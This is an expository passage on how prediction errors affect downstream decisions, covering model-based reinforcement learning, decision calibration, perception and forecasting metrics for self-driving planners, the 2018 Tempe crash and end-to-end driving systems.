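Zheng and colleagues report that RADAR separated harmful from harmless shifts more reliably than tests that use only the data. But RADAR detects harm only after it has begun, so it would not flag a wrong forecast that has not yet changed a decision, such as the van's forecast of 5 for route B before the roadworks.

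### World models trained on likelihood or on value

In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and uses it to plan a sequence of actions with the highest total reward. Researchers usually train the model to maximize likelihood, a measure of how much probability it assigned to the states that actually followed.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a model with higher likelihood does not always earn more reward. They compared likelihood with reward for 1,000 models of a simulated cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but likelihood on data covering the full range of possible states had no clear relationship to reward.

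They also searched for changes to a cart model's last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The altered model earned a reward of 98, down from 176, though its likelihood was slightly higher. Its planned actions looked much like the original's except at one moment. This shows that a good likelihood score can't rule out a bad model, but it doesn't show that bad models are common, because the researchers searched for this one deliberately. In ordinary training on the cart, though, reward peaked and then declined while the likelihood on held-out data was still improving.

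Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to states near an expert's path, and the cart then needed less data to learn the task. But models trained only on states very close to that path did worse, because they failed when the cart strayed from it. The method also requires knowing a good path in advance.

A more radical approach is to stop predicting states accurately and predict only value, the total future reward the program can expect. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. A model that always predicts a third state worth 5 is always wrong about the resulting state, but it gives the action its correct value of 5. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a deliberate, task-relevant misspecification and notes that a small model can be enough if it has to serve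 only a limited set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and value functions.

The model's estimate of an action's value can become wrong when the rewards change. If the state worth 10 becomes worth 20 and the other two keep their values, the action is then worth 10, but the model still estimates 5.

The best-known system of this type is MuZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). MuZero turns what it observes, such as a game screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. For each possible action, its model predicts the reward and the next hidden state. From that next state, it predicts the value and the likely next moves. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and moves with results from real play and from MuZero's own search. The hidden state does not have to contain enough information to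 reconstruct the screen.

Training on value can select the wrong model when the model's predictions are random. In the example above, a correct model predicts 10 half the time and 0 half the time. Its prediction matches a separately drawn real outcome only half the time, so its average squared error is 50. A model that always predicts 6 has an average squared error of 26, so training selects it even though its value is wrong. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that this bias affects a family of losses, including MuZero's, and corrects it by subtracting the variance of the model's predictions. This lowers the correct model's score to 25 and leaves the other model's at 26. The original MuZero avoids the problem because its model predicts a single next state.

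*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model predicts value. The researchers trained 80 agents on the cart task, a simulated lunar landing and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned. Predictions one or two steps ahead were almost exact, but errors grew with the number of steps, even when the actions came from MuZero's own policy.

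When He and colleagues checked every possible sequence of four actions, or eight on the cart task, they found that the less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the worse its model predicted the reward. On the cart and landing tasks, models from early in training also wrongly estimated the value of the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits how much planning can help, since a search can't identify a better strategy if the model gives it the wrong value.

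MuZero normally guides its search with a policy network that favors familiar moves. He et al. removed this guidance so that the search relied on the learned model alone. Planning then failed completely on the landing task and in Breakout. It worked somewhat on the cart task, but much worse than the same search with the true rules. With the guidance restored, planning beat the policy network alone on the cart and landing tasks, but not in Breakout. The policy network therefore both speeds up the search and keeps it among actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

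These results don't show that training on value caused the failures. He and colleagues didn't test a model trained to predict observations, and such models also fail on unfamiliar data. In Lambert and colleagues' experiments, likelihood-trained models that had seen only the planner's own runs predicted poorly in the rest of the state space. He and colleagues suspect that predicting observations would generalize better when data are scarce, because an observation contains more information than a reward, but they leave this to future work.

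### Calibrating predictions for many decisions

A team that doesn't know how others will use its predictions can train for accuracy and then correct the errors that would mislead users. The usual standard is calibration, which for a rain forecast means that it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and likewise for every other probability. Gopalan and Hu explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) that someone who sees only a calibrated forecast can do no better than act as if it were the true probability.

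An uncalibrated forecast may be harmless for one decision and harmful for another. In an example from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024), the forecast chance of rain is 40% on half of all days and 60% on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the days in the first half and 80% in the second. A person who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% still makes the right choice every day, given the true chance of rain.

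A second person loses 0.3 by carrying an umbrella and 1 by getting wet. This person should carry one when the chance of rain exceeds 30%, and so carries it whenever the forecast is 40%. Leaving it at home on those days would lose only 0.2 on average, so the regret is 0.1 on half of all days, or 0.05 overall. Hu and Wu prove that if forecasts are off by g on average, the largest possible loss from miscalibration, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, is between g² and 2g. Here g is 0.2, so the largest possible loss is between 0.04 and 0.4.

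Full calibration is impractical when there are many possible outcomes, because the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with their number. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose a weaker requirement called decision calibration. It applies to a chosen set of decision problems, each with its own loss, and requires that

average loss if outcomes followed the forecasts = average loss with the real outcomes

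This must hold for every pairing of a loss in the set with a decision rule that would be optimal for some loss in the set. As a result, each user does at least as well by choosing the action that minimizes their own expected loss under the forecast as by using any other rule in the set, and can calculate their average loss in advance.

The 40% and 60% forecasts fail this test even for the first person. They imply that the umbrella choice will be wrong on 40% of days, but it is wrong on only 20%. Changing the forecasts to 20% and 80% corrects both this estimate and the second person's choice. The first person doesn't need forecasts this accurate. Forecasts of 5% and 35%, equally common and each followed by rain on 20% of days, could replace the 20% forecast, because both lead the first person to leave the umbrella at home and their average is right. The second person would still choose wrongly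 on days with a forecast of 35%.

Zhao and colleagues show how to achieve decision calibration, up to a small error, for all decisions with at most K actions. Their algorithm searches for a division of the forecasts into K groups, one per action, that makes the average forecasts and the actual frequencies differ as much as possible. It then shifts the forecasts in each group by the difference and repeats until no large difference remains. The data required grow only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. The corrections don't increase squared error, apart from a small sampling error.

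They tested the method on a network that sorts images of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. A hospital that used the network's probabilities to decide whom to treat would have suffered much greater losses than it expected. After recalibration, the expected and actual losses almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions with three actions each, recalibration improved the decisions only slightly, and its main benefit was predicting their losses more accurately. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the method still helped, but it helped less and overfit more easily.

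A decision-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Gopalan and Hu note that a forecaster who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is perfectly calibrated. Decision calibration is also averaged over the whole population, so a disease predictor can satisfy it while being wrong for patients with a particular medical history. A stronger standard, multicalibration, also requires calibration within many overlapping subgroups.

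The method is harder to apply to problems like the route grid, because it needs more data as the number of actions grows, and the number of possible routes grows rapidly with the size of a network. Zhao and colleagues' guarantees also require each action's loss to be linear in the quantities predicted. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, study other losses by rewriting them as linear functions of m features of the outcome. They prove that even checking decision calibration then takes a number of samples that grows at least as fast as √m, and m can be enormous or infinite. The requirement no longer depends on m if users respond smoothly, choosing an action less often as its predicted loss rises, but many optimizers always take the action with the lowest predicted loss.

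Finally, the guarantee holds only for the population that supplied the recalibration data. It covers a new decision within the chosen set, but if the population changes, the forecasts have to be recalibrated.

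## Object detection and motion forecasting for a driving planner

In most of the cases so far, one model supplied one decision step, but many self-driving vehicles use a longer chain. A detector uses camera images or lidar (laser distance measurements) to find the objects around the vehicle and draws a box around each. A tracker links the boxes over time to estimate speeds, a forecaster predicts where each object will go, and a planner chooses a path that avoids them all. Some developers now train the whole chain together, but Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, note that modular systems remain popular because they are easier to interpret, validate and develop. Developers who work on one module at a time need a separate metric for each.

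### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each box a confidence, and engineers set the minimum confidence for a box to count. Precision is the share of counted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box. Accepting less confident boxes usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision is the mean of these scores over object classes, such as cars and pedestrians.

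Suppose a self-driving van has five cars and five pedestrians around it. One detector misses a parked car 30 meters behind the van, and another misses a pedestrian 10 meters in front of it. Each detects the other nine objects and has no false positives. Each detector's average precision is 1 for the class it detects completely and 0.8 for the other class, where its precision is 1 but its recall stops at 80%. Both therefore have a mean average precision of 0.9, although only the second detector's error is likely to kill somebody.

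The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), named after a widely used driving dataset, is more detailed. Half of it is mean average precision, and the other half measures errors in the position, size, orientation, speed and other attributes of the boxes that match a real object. The two detectors would still tie if their boxes were equally accurate. Both scores remain standard, and *DriveMamba* (2026), which describes a driving system, uses them to evaluate object detection.

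### Comparing plans under true and detected objects

An early alternative was to measure how much a detector's errors change the vehicle's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to plan by imitating the 1.2 million vehicle paths in the nuScenes training data. The network takes a map and the objects from the last two seconds, and predicts the probability that the vehicle will be in each 0.3-meter-wide cell of the area around it at each moment over roughly the next four seconds.

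They run this planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Their metric, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), is

PKL = sum over future moments of Σ p·ln(p/q)

where p is the probability of a cell given the true objects, q is its probability given the detected objects, and Σ adds up all the cells. To simplify, suppose there is one future moment and two cells, one before a crossing and one beyond it. With the pedestrian in view, the planner gives a 90% probability to stopping before the crossing. Without the pedestrian, it gives 10%. The PKL is 0.9·ln(9) + 0.1·ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If missing the parked car behind the van leaves the plan at 90%, the PKL is 0.

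When Philion and colleagues deleted vehicles from real scenes, PKL rose more for vehicles that were close or moving fast, while NDS hardly changed. They also ranked the errors of a leading detector. In the worst case, a false object directly in front of the vehicle changed the plan from driving on to stopping. One of the best-scoring scenes contained several false pedestrians, but they didn't affect the plan because the vehicle was waiting at a light. Philion and colleagues acknowledge that people on the sidewalk would matter to a robotaxi looking for its passenger.

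Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of short animations of the same scene with different detection errors, and asked which errors were more dangerous. They used 75 scenes on which PKL and NDS disagreed, and workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 responses. The study left out scenes where the metrics agreed, so 79% is not a measure of how often PKL is right overall. NDS is also designed for whole datasets, so they had to approximate it for each clip. Some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, for example by describing a collision when the vehicle had only detected a false object. The workers also judged danger by eye, without seeing what a vehicle with those errors would have done.

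### Errors that change the ranking of plans

In *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, Li and Yang (2023) measure how perception errors change the planner's comparison of its options, because the size of the resulting change in path does not reliably show how harmful an error is. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, an error that makes it switch sides changes its path a great deal but does no harm. If it misjudges an obstacle's position slightly, its path may barely change and still end in a collision.

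In one of their examples, a vehicle 2 meters wide drives down the middle of a road 6 meters wide with a cone ahead. Hitting the cone has a utility of −10, braking hard −5, and driving past without contact 0. The cone stands between 2 and 3 meters left of center, so driving on is better than braking by a margin of 5. The detector places it between 0 and 1 meter left of center, which makes driving on appear worse by 5. This error changes the margin by −10 and reverses the ranking. If the detector had instead placed the cone between 2 and 3 meters right of center, the position error would have been larger, but the margin would have stayed at 5.

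Li and Yang show that when the planner maximizes expected utility, any error can be split into a planning-critical part, which accounts for the whole change in the margin between two given actions, and a planning-invariant part, which doesn't affect that margin. In the cone example, the critical part makes up one-third of the error's squared size. The split resembles Lee and colleagues' projection for route costs, which removes the part of a prediction error that can't affect the decision.

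A critical error doesn't always reverse the ranking. If the detector gives a 40% chance that the cone is in the van's way and a 60% chance that it is in its true place, driving on has an expected utility of −4. That is still better than braking, but the margin has fallen from 5 to 1. A metric based only on the chosen action would be zero here. Li and Yang's score, TIP, is the largest fall in the margin between the truly best action and any alternative, so it would be 4. A critical error can also widen the margin in favor of the right action.

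They then removed a stationary obstacle from the scene ahead of a vehicle traveling at 14 meters per second. One version of the planner braked gently for comfort, so it needed about 30 meters to stop. With this planner, TIP rated missing an obstacle at 30 meters as worse than missing one at 20 or 25 meters, because the vehicle would hit the closer obstacles even if it detected them. PKL rated missing the closest obstacle as worst. TIP's ranking is correct if every collision is equally bad. But detecting an obstacle at 20 meters would still let the vehicle slow down before hitting it, and TIP ignores any such benefit that the planner's utility function leaves out.

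Li and Yang also followed a detector through 15 passes over its training data. NDS tended to keep rising, but neither PKL nor TIP improved significantly after the seventh pass, and on each, some intermediate versions scored better than the final one. This suggests that late training improved detections that didn't matter to the planner, although Li and Yang didn't test these versions on the road. When they compared three finished detectors, NDS, PKL and TIP all gave the same ranking.

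In Li and Yang's own human study, ten drivers judged which scene had the more serious errors in 258 pairs of scenes. Drivers agreed with TIP in 82% of the cases where it disagreed with NDS and 61% of the cases where it disagreed with PKL. Scores like TIP depend on the planner, so Li and Yang advise comparing only scores from the same planner.

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for perception errors that standard metrics miss. They found in simulation that perception outputs can score very well on these metrics and still contain errors that make a planner break driving rules. Because they looked for such errors deliberately, their result doesn't show how often a real detector makes them.

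### Measuring the braking an error would require

More recent metrics often replace the planner with simple physics, which makes scores easier to interpret. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate how hard a vehicle would have to brake because of each error. For an object moving at a steady speed, the required deceleration is

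(closing speed)² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

If the van travels at 10 meters per second with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, it covers 3 meters before it starts to brake. To stop before reaching the missed pedestrian 10 meters ahead, it must then decelerate at 100 / (2 × 7), or 7.1 m/s². Kaul and colleagues class anything above 6 m/s² as emergency braking. The parked car behind the van requires no braking.

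One study scores a missed object by the highest deceleration it requires while undetected. For a phantom, an object the detector reports but that doesn't exist, the study multiplies the average deceleration by the time the phantom lasts. A phantom that requires 1.5 m/s² for six seconds therefore scores higher than one that requires 6 m/s² for one second. On two public datasets, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the study's thresholds for critical errors.

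The table gives their results for cars in nuScenes. The total speed loss is the speed the vehicle would lose if it braked for every phantom on a possible collision course.

| Detection system | Phantom cars | Total needless speed loss (m/s) | Missed cars | Total braking required by misses (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 36,239 | 60,242 | 3,252 | 7,550 |
| CenterPoint | 40,172 | 39,955 | 3,554 | 8,247 |
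| BEVFusion | 3,440 | 4,723 | 3,865 | 9,766 |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom objects than CenterPoint but about 50% more needless braking, because each one led to more braking on average. BEVFusion produced by far the fewest phantoms but missed the most cars. A team choosing between the systems would have to decide for itself how many needless slowdowns are worth accepting to avoid one missed car, because that can't be determined from these metrics.

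The scores also overstate the danger. The collision check ignores lanes, so a vehicle on the opposite side of the road can count as a threat if it could swerve. About 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the self-driving car's path, half of them more than 20 meters to the side. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the metrics to find errors worth examining, not to certify that a system is safe.

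*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) modifies average precision by leaving out objects hidden from view. It also compares the corners of boxes instead of their centers, because planning depends on how much clearance the vehicle has. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because a lane detection error can change which objects matter.

### Testing detectors in a simulator

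All of these metrics are open-loop. They compare a system's outputs with recorded data, so the outputs never affect what happens next. In closed-loop evaluation, the system controls a vehicle, usually in a simulator, and its outputs change the situation it has to respond to. If it brakes late, for example, the vehicle ends up closer to the car in front.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that squared error in predicting an expert driver's actions was only very weakly correlated with how well a model drove. That study tested models that produce driving actions, however, and the standard metrics for detectors seem to be much better indicators of driving performance.

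*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 detectors in the same driving system, each on 36 simulated routes with heavy traffic. The driving score combined the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and broken traffic rules. The table shows the absolute correlation between each open-loop score and the driving score.

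| Open-loop score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average distance between plans | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision weighted by heading accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Distance between the plans' endpoints | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The two distances compare the planner's path under true and detected objects. They were supposed to reflect driving better than average precision, but they did worse. With only 16 detectors, though, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.61 to 0.95, so the ranking of the metrics is uncertain. Schreier and colleagues tested simple distances, not PKL or TIP, and used only one planner. Eight of the 16 detectors were also half-trained versions of the other eight, which probably widened the range of quality. Most metrics can distinguish a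 poor detector from a good one, but it is harder to choose between two good ones.

Even so, the results are a serious objection to abandoning average precision. Detectors with fewer errors overall usually make fewer dangerous ones, just as more accurate sales forecasts mostly led to lower inventory costs in Marik and colleagues' comparison. Calculating the open-loop scores also took only about four minutes, while testing one detector in the simulator took three days.

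Schreier and colleagues then gave nearby objects more weight in average precision, which raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the overall driving score. They explain that the weighted metric favors cautious vehicles, which complete less of their routes.

The same trade-off could arise when developers weight a detector's training loss. Kaul and colleagues describe several such losses, including one that emphasizes the near side of each box and a safety-adapted one for detecting pedestrians. These losses bring some information about the driving decision into training without running a planner. The near-side loss improved mean average precision, but that metric evaluates only the detector, so the improvement doesn't show that a vehicle would drive better.

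### Forecast accuracy and driving performance

Researchers usually score motion forecasting models by displacement error. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between an object's predicted and actual positions, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of the forecast. If a three-step forecast is off by 1, 2 and 3 meters, its ADE is 2 meters and its FDE is 3 meters. Neither metric depends on the direction of the error, so placing a cyclist 1 meter too close to the curb counts the same as placing them 1 meter too close to a van.

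Many forecasts give several possible paths, often six, and the scores minADE and minFDE count only the path closest to what happened. A forecaster can thus get a good score from a path to which it assigned a low probability. One of the two planners that Bouzidi and colleagues tested uses only the most probable path, so it would ignore the low-probability path. On these scores, the top 100 entries on the public leaderboard for the Argoverse 2 dataset differ by less than 15 centimeters of error.

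Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether a lower displacement error leads to better driving. They ran eight forecasters in a simulator with two planners, a simple one that reacts from moment to moment and a more sophisticated one that allows for uncertainty. They measured driving performance as the average of scores for safety, speed and smoothness. Average displacement error (ADE) on recorded data had no significant correlation with driving performance under either planner. With the sophisticated planner, forecasters with larger errors tended to be associated with better driving.

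When Tran and colleagues measured ADE during the simulated drives instead of on recordings, lower error correlated with better driving. They attribute the difference to the "dynamics gap". Suppose a forecaster predicts that other drivers will give way, so the planner pulls out and the other drivers brake. In a recording where the vehicle waited, those drivers never braked, so the recording can't show how accurate the forecaster would be once the planner acts on its forecasts.

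They calculate that this gap accounts for 77% of the disparity between recorded error and driving performance with the simple planner and 70% with the sophisticated one. By the same calculation, allowing for several possible paths accounts for 70% with the simple planner, so the two effects must overlap and the percentages can't be treated as shares of a whole. The correlations are also rough because they are based on only eight forecasters.

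Computation time also mattered. The sophisticated planner needs many forecasts to compare its options, so it can compare fewer of them when the forecaster is slow. Tran and colleagues varied the time allowed for each simulation step, with 1/30 of a second corresponding to real time. The table shows driving performance for six of the forecasters. Higher scores are better.

| Forecaster | Seconds per forecast | 1/30 second per step | 1/3 second per step | 1 second per step |
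|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (small neural network) | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (neural network) | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN (neural network) | 0.024 | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, the constant-speed forecaster, which assumes that everyone keeps moving at the same speed, led to better driving than any of the neural networks. With 30 times as long for each step, the LSTM did slightly better than constant speed but didn't beat constant acceleration. Faster computers would narrow these differences, so the exact ranking may not hold today. But ADE doesn't measure computation time, so a team that selected forecasters by ADE alone would miss the effect of computation time on driving.

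Bouzidi and colleagues more recently compared three neural forecasters and smaller versions of each, using two planners. They selected simulated scenes in which the vehicle's path crossed or merged with someone else's. Here too, higher open-loop accuracy didn't always lead to better driving. In some cases, a planner drove at least as well with a forecaster that had up to 86% fewer parameters as it did with the full-size version.

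The other road users in this simulation followed their recorded paths whatever the vehicle did. Their reactions can't explain the mismatch, so the dynamics gap explains at most part of it. Bouzidi and colleagues point to how well the forecaster suits the planner and how consistent its forecasts are from moment to moment. Competitions collect only one forecast per scene, so they can't measure consistency. However, Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between consistency and driving performance. The two studies may disagree because they used different planners and simulators.

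Open-loop metrics can still be made to predict closed-loop results better. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) studied complete driving policies and found even weaker correlations between open-loop and closed-loop results than earlier work had. Giving more weight to errors in situations where the model is uncertain raised the correlation by 13% in one simulator. Tran and colleagues describe training losses that give more weight to road users whose movements would make the vehicle react. Those losses still use recorded data, so a forecaster can learn from them which road users matter but not how those road users would respond to the vehicle.

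### The 2018 collision in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs a timeline of what the system detected, beginning 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was traveling at about 44 mph.

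| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the test vehicle's lane |
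| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the test vehicle's path |

The system detected the woman early but never labeled her a pedestrian. It forecast an object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to continue along the lane. The system assigned no goal to an object labeled "other" and treated it as stationary.

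Whenever the label changed, the forecaster stopped using the object's earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so with each new label the system treated a woman steadily crossing the road as a new, stationary object. When the label stayed the same long enough for the system to detect movement, the forecast was still wrong because it showed her following the lane. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the design didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

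At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the system detected an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The vehicle was traveling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

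The late forecast probably did more harm than the pause. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. By a rough calculation, braking within those limits as soon as the system recognized the emergency would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the vehicle was 74 meters away and could have stopped in about 42 meters.

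The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a cell phone, not the software. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-installed emergency braking during automated driving.

Much of the software failure came from how the modules interacted. The classifier kept changing the woman's label, and the forecaster made these errors far more harmful by discarding her earlier positions. A metric that counted wrong labels would not have measured this harm, because the harm depended on what the forecaster did after each change. Uber later changed the forecaster to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second pause. It reran the sensor data with the new software and told the NTSB that the system would have started braking more than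 four seconds before the original time of impact. That simulation included other changes too, so it doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions would have helped on its own.

The crash provides no evidence that a prediction loss was to blame or that decision-focused training would have prevented it. To test that, Uber would have had to rerun the crash with the same software but a classifier trained on a different loss. Such a loss might have produced steadier labels, but if the label had stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle", the forecaster would still have predicted that the woman was traveling along her lane.

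## Driving systems trained end to end

To reduce errors that arise between modules, as they did in the Tempe crash, developers can join the modules into one network and train them together on the path the vehicle plans. The standard early example is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls UniAD a "conceptual turning point". Newer systems drive much better, but UniAD's ablations, which remove parts of the system to see what each contributes, remain useful.

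### How a planning loss reaches the perception layers

A detector in a modular chain usually passes on only the boxes above its confidence threshold, and training can't send a usable gradient back through that cutoff. UniAD's modules instead pass on queries, which are lists of 256 numbers that each represent one road user, one piece of the map or the self-driving vehicle.

UniAD converts camera images into a grid of features seen from above. Four modules then track road users, map the road, forecast movements and predict which areas will be occupied. The planner combines the vehicle's own query with the overhead features and outputs a path for the next three seconds. Because these steps are differentiable, training can trace an error in the path back to the layers that contributed to it.

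Suppose a perception layer estimates that the road ahead is clear for 24 meters. The planner sets a driving distance of half that, 12 meters, but a human driver drove 10 meters in the same situation. The squared error is 4, and its slope with respect to the planned distance is also 4. The planned distance grows by 0.5 meters for each extra meter of estimated clear road, so the slope with respect to the estimate is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Because this slope is positive, a training step lowers the estimate.

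But the estimate may have been right. If the road really was clear for 24 meters, the fault is in the planner's rule, yet adjusting only the perception layer to reduce the planning loss would push the estimate down to 20. Adding the squared error of the estimate as an auxiliary loss stops the fall at 23.2. UniAD uses the same remedy on a larger scale:

total loss = tracking + mapping + forecasting + occupancy + planning

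The planning term is the squared distance from the path a human drove, plus a penalty for overlapping other road users or passing very close to them.

The planning loss did not train the whole network. During joint training, Hu, Yang and colleagues saved memory by freezing the layers that process the images and build the overhead view. The loss could therefore change how later layers used the image features, but not which features the frozen layers extracted. It also did not train the occupancy module, because the planner uses that module's output only after training, in a separate step that moves the finished path away from occupied areas.

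### What the auxiliary tasks contributed

The ablations used nuScenes, the driving dataset behind the NDS detection score. The planning results are averages over the three-second path.

| Tasks in training | Distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
| Planning, tracking, mapping, forecasting | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| All five | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
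| All five, as separate outputs of shared features | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

The auxiliary tasks reduced the distance by 11% and collisions by 44%. Most of the drop in collisions came with the occupancy module, and some of that was probably due to the avoidance step rather than joint training. In another ablation, adding the avoidance step alone lowered the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05%.

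The system in the last row had the same tasks, but its modules didn't pass their results to the planner, and it did worse than planning alone. The extra labels helped only when the planner could use what the other modules had learned from them.

Forecasting error also fell, from 0.815 meters when forecasting was trained alone to 0.736 with tracking and mapping, and to 0.710 with occupancy as well. Adding the planning loss raised it slightly, to 0.728. Tracking and mapping scores hardly changed. *DualAD* (2024), a later design, also lost a little perception accuracy in end-to-end training. This fits the results from routing and electricity, where models trained on decisions often predicted less accurately.

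### Planning without cameras

All of these planning results are open-loop, and *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that UniAD had not been shown to work in closed-loop tests. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) asked whether the nuScenes planning scores measure driving ability at all.

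Li and colleagues trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that uses no camera images. Its only inputs are the vehicle's speed, acceleration and heading angle, together called ego status, and a command to turn or go straight. An earlier network of this kind, AD-MLP, also used the vehicle's past path, which Li and colleagues left out because a human driver had produced it. They also added a metric for how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road.

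| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Distance from the human path | Collisions | Road-edge crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, a similar system | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

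A network given no view of the road did about as well as the best camera-based systems on the two standard metrics. Giving UniAD, a camera-based system, full access to ego status (the car's own motion, such as its speed and acceleration) cut the distance between its planned path and the human driver's by 55%, five times the reduction from all of its auxiliary tasks combined.

Part of the explanation is the dataset, in which 73.9% of the driving is straight ahead. The rest is the loss, which measures how closely the network imitates the human driver's path. Once a driver starts braking for a pedestrian, the car's deceleration predicts its path for the next few seconds, so the network can get a low loss by continuing the deceleration without detecting the pedestrian. That doesn't work when the network is driving, because there is no human to start braking.

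Cameras helped UniAD stay on the road, but the standard metrics didn't measure this. When Li and colleagues added a mapping task to a simple camera-based planner, its average distance from the human path rose from 0.55 to 0.96 meters and its collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%. A team that relied on these averages would have removed the mapping task, even though road-edge crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%. The collision rate in turns also fell, from 2.25% to 0.78%, but turns make up only 13% of the test scenes.

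### Causal confusion

A system shows causal confusion when it relies on a cue that accompanies the right action without causing it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives the classic example of a driving model that can see the dashboard. The human driver brakes for a hazard, and braking turns on an indicator light. The model may learn to brake when the light is on.

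Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, and the driver brakes in ten separate stretches of ten frames each. In each frame, a light shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stretch and the first frame after it, so it is right in 98% of frames. If that rule controls the car, the car never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

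Li and colleagues tested which inputs a trained version of VAD relied on by altering one input at a time.

| Change to the input | Distance from the human path | Collisions | Detection score (NDS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 45.5 |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 45.5 |
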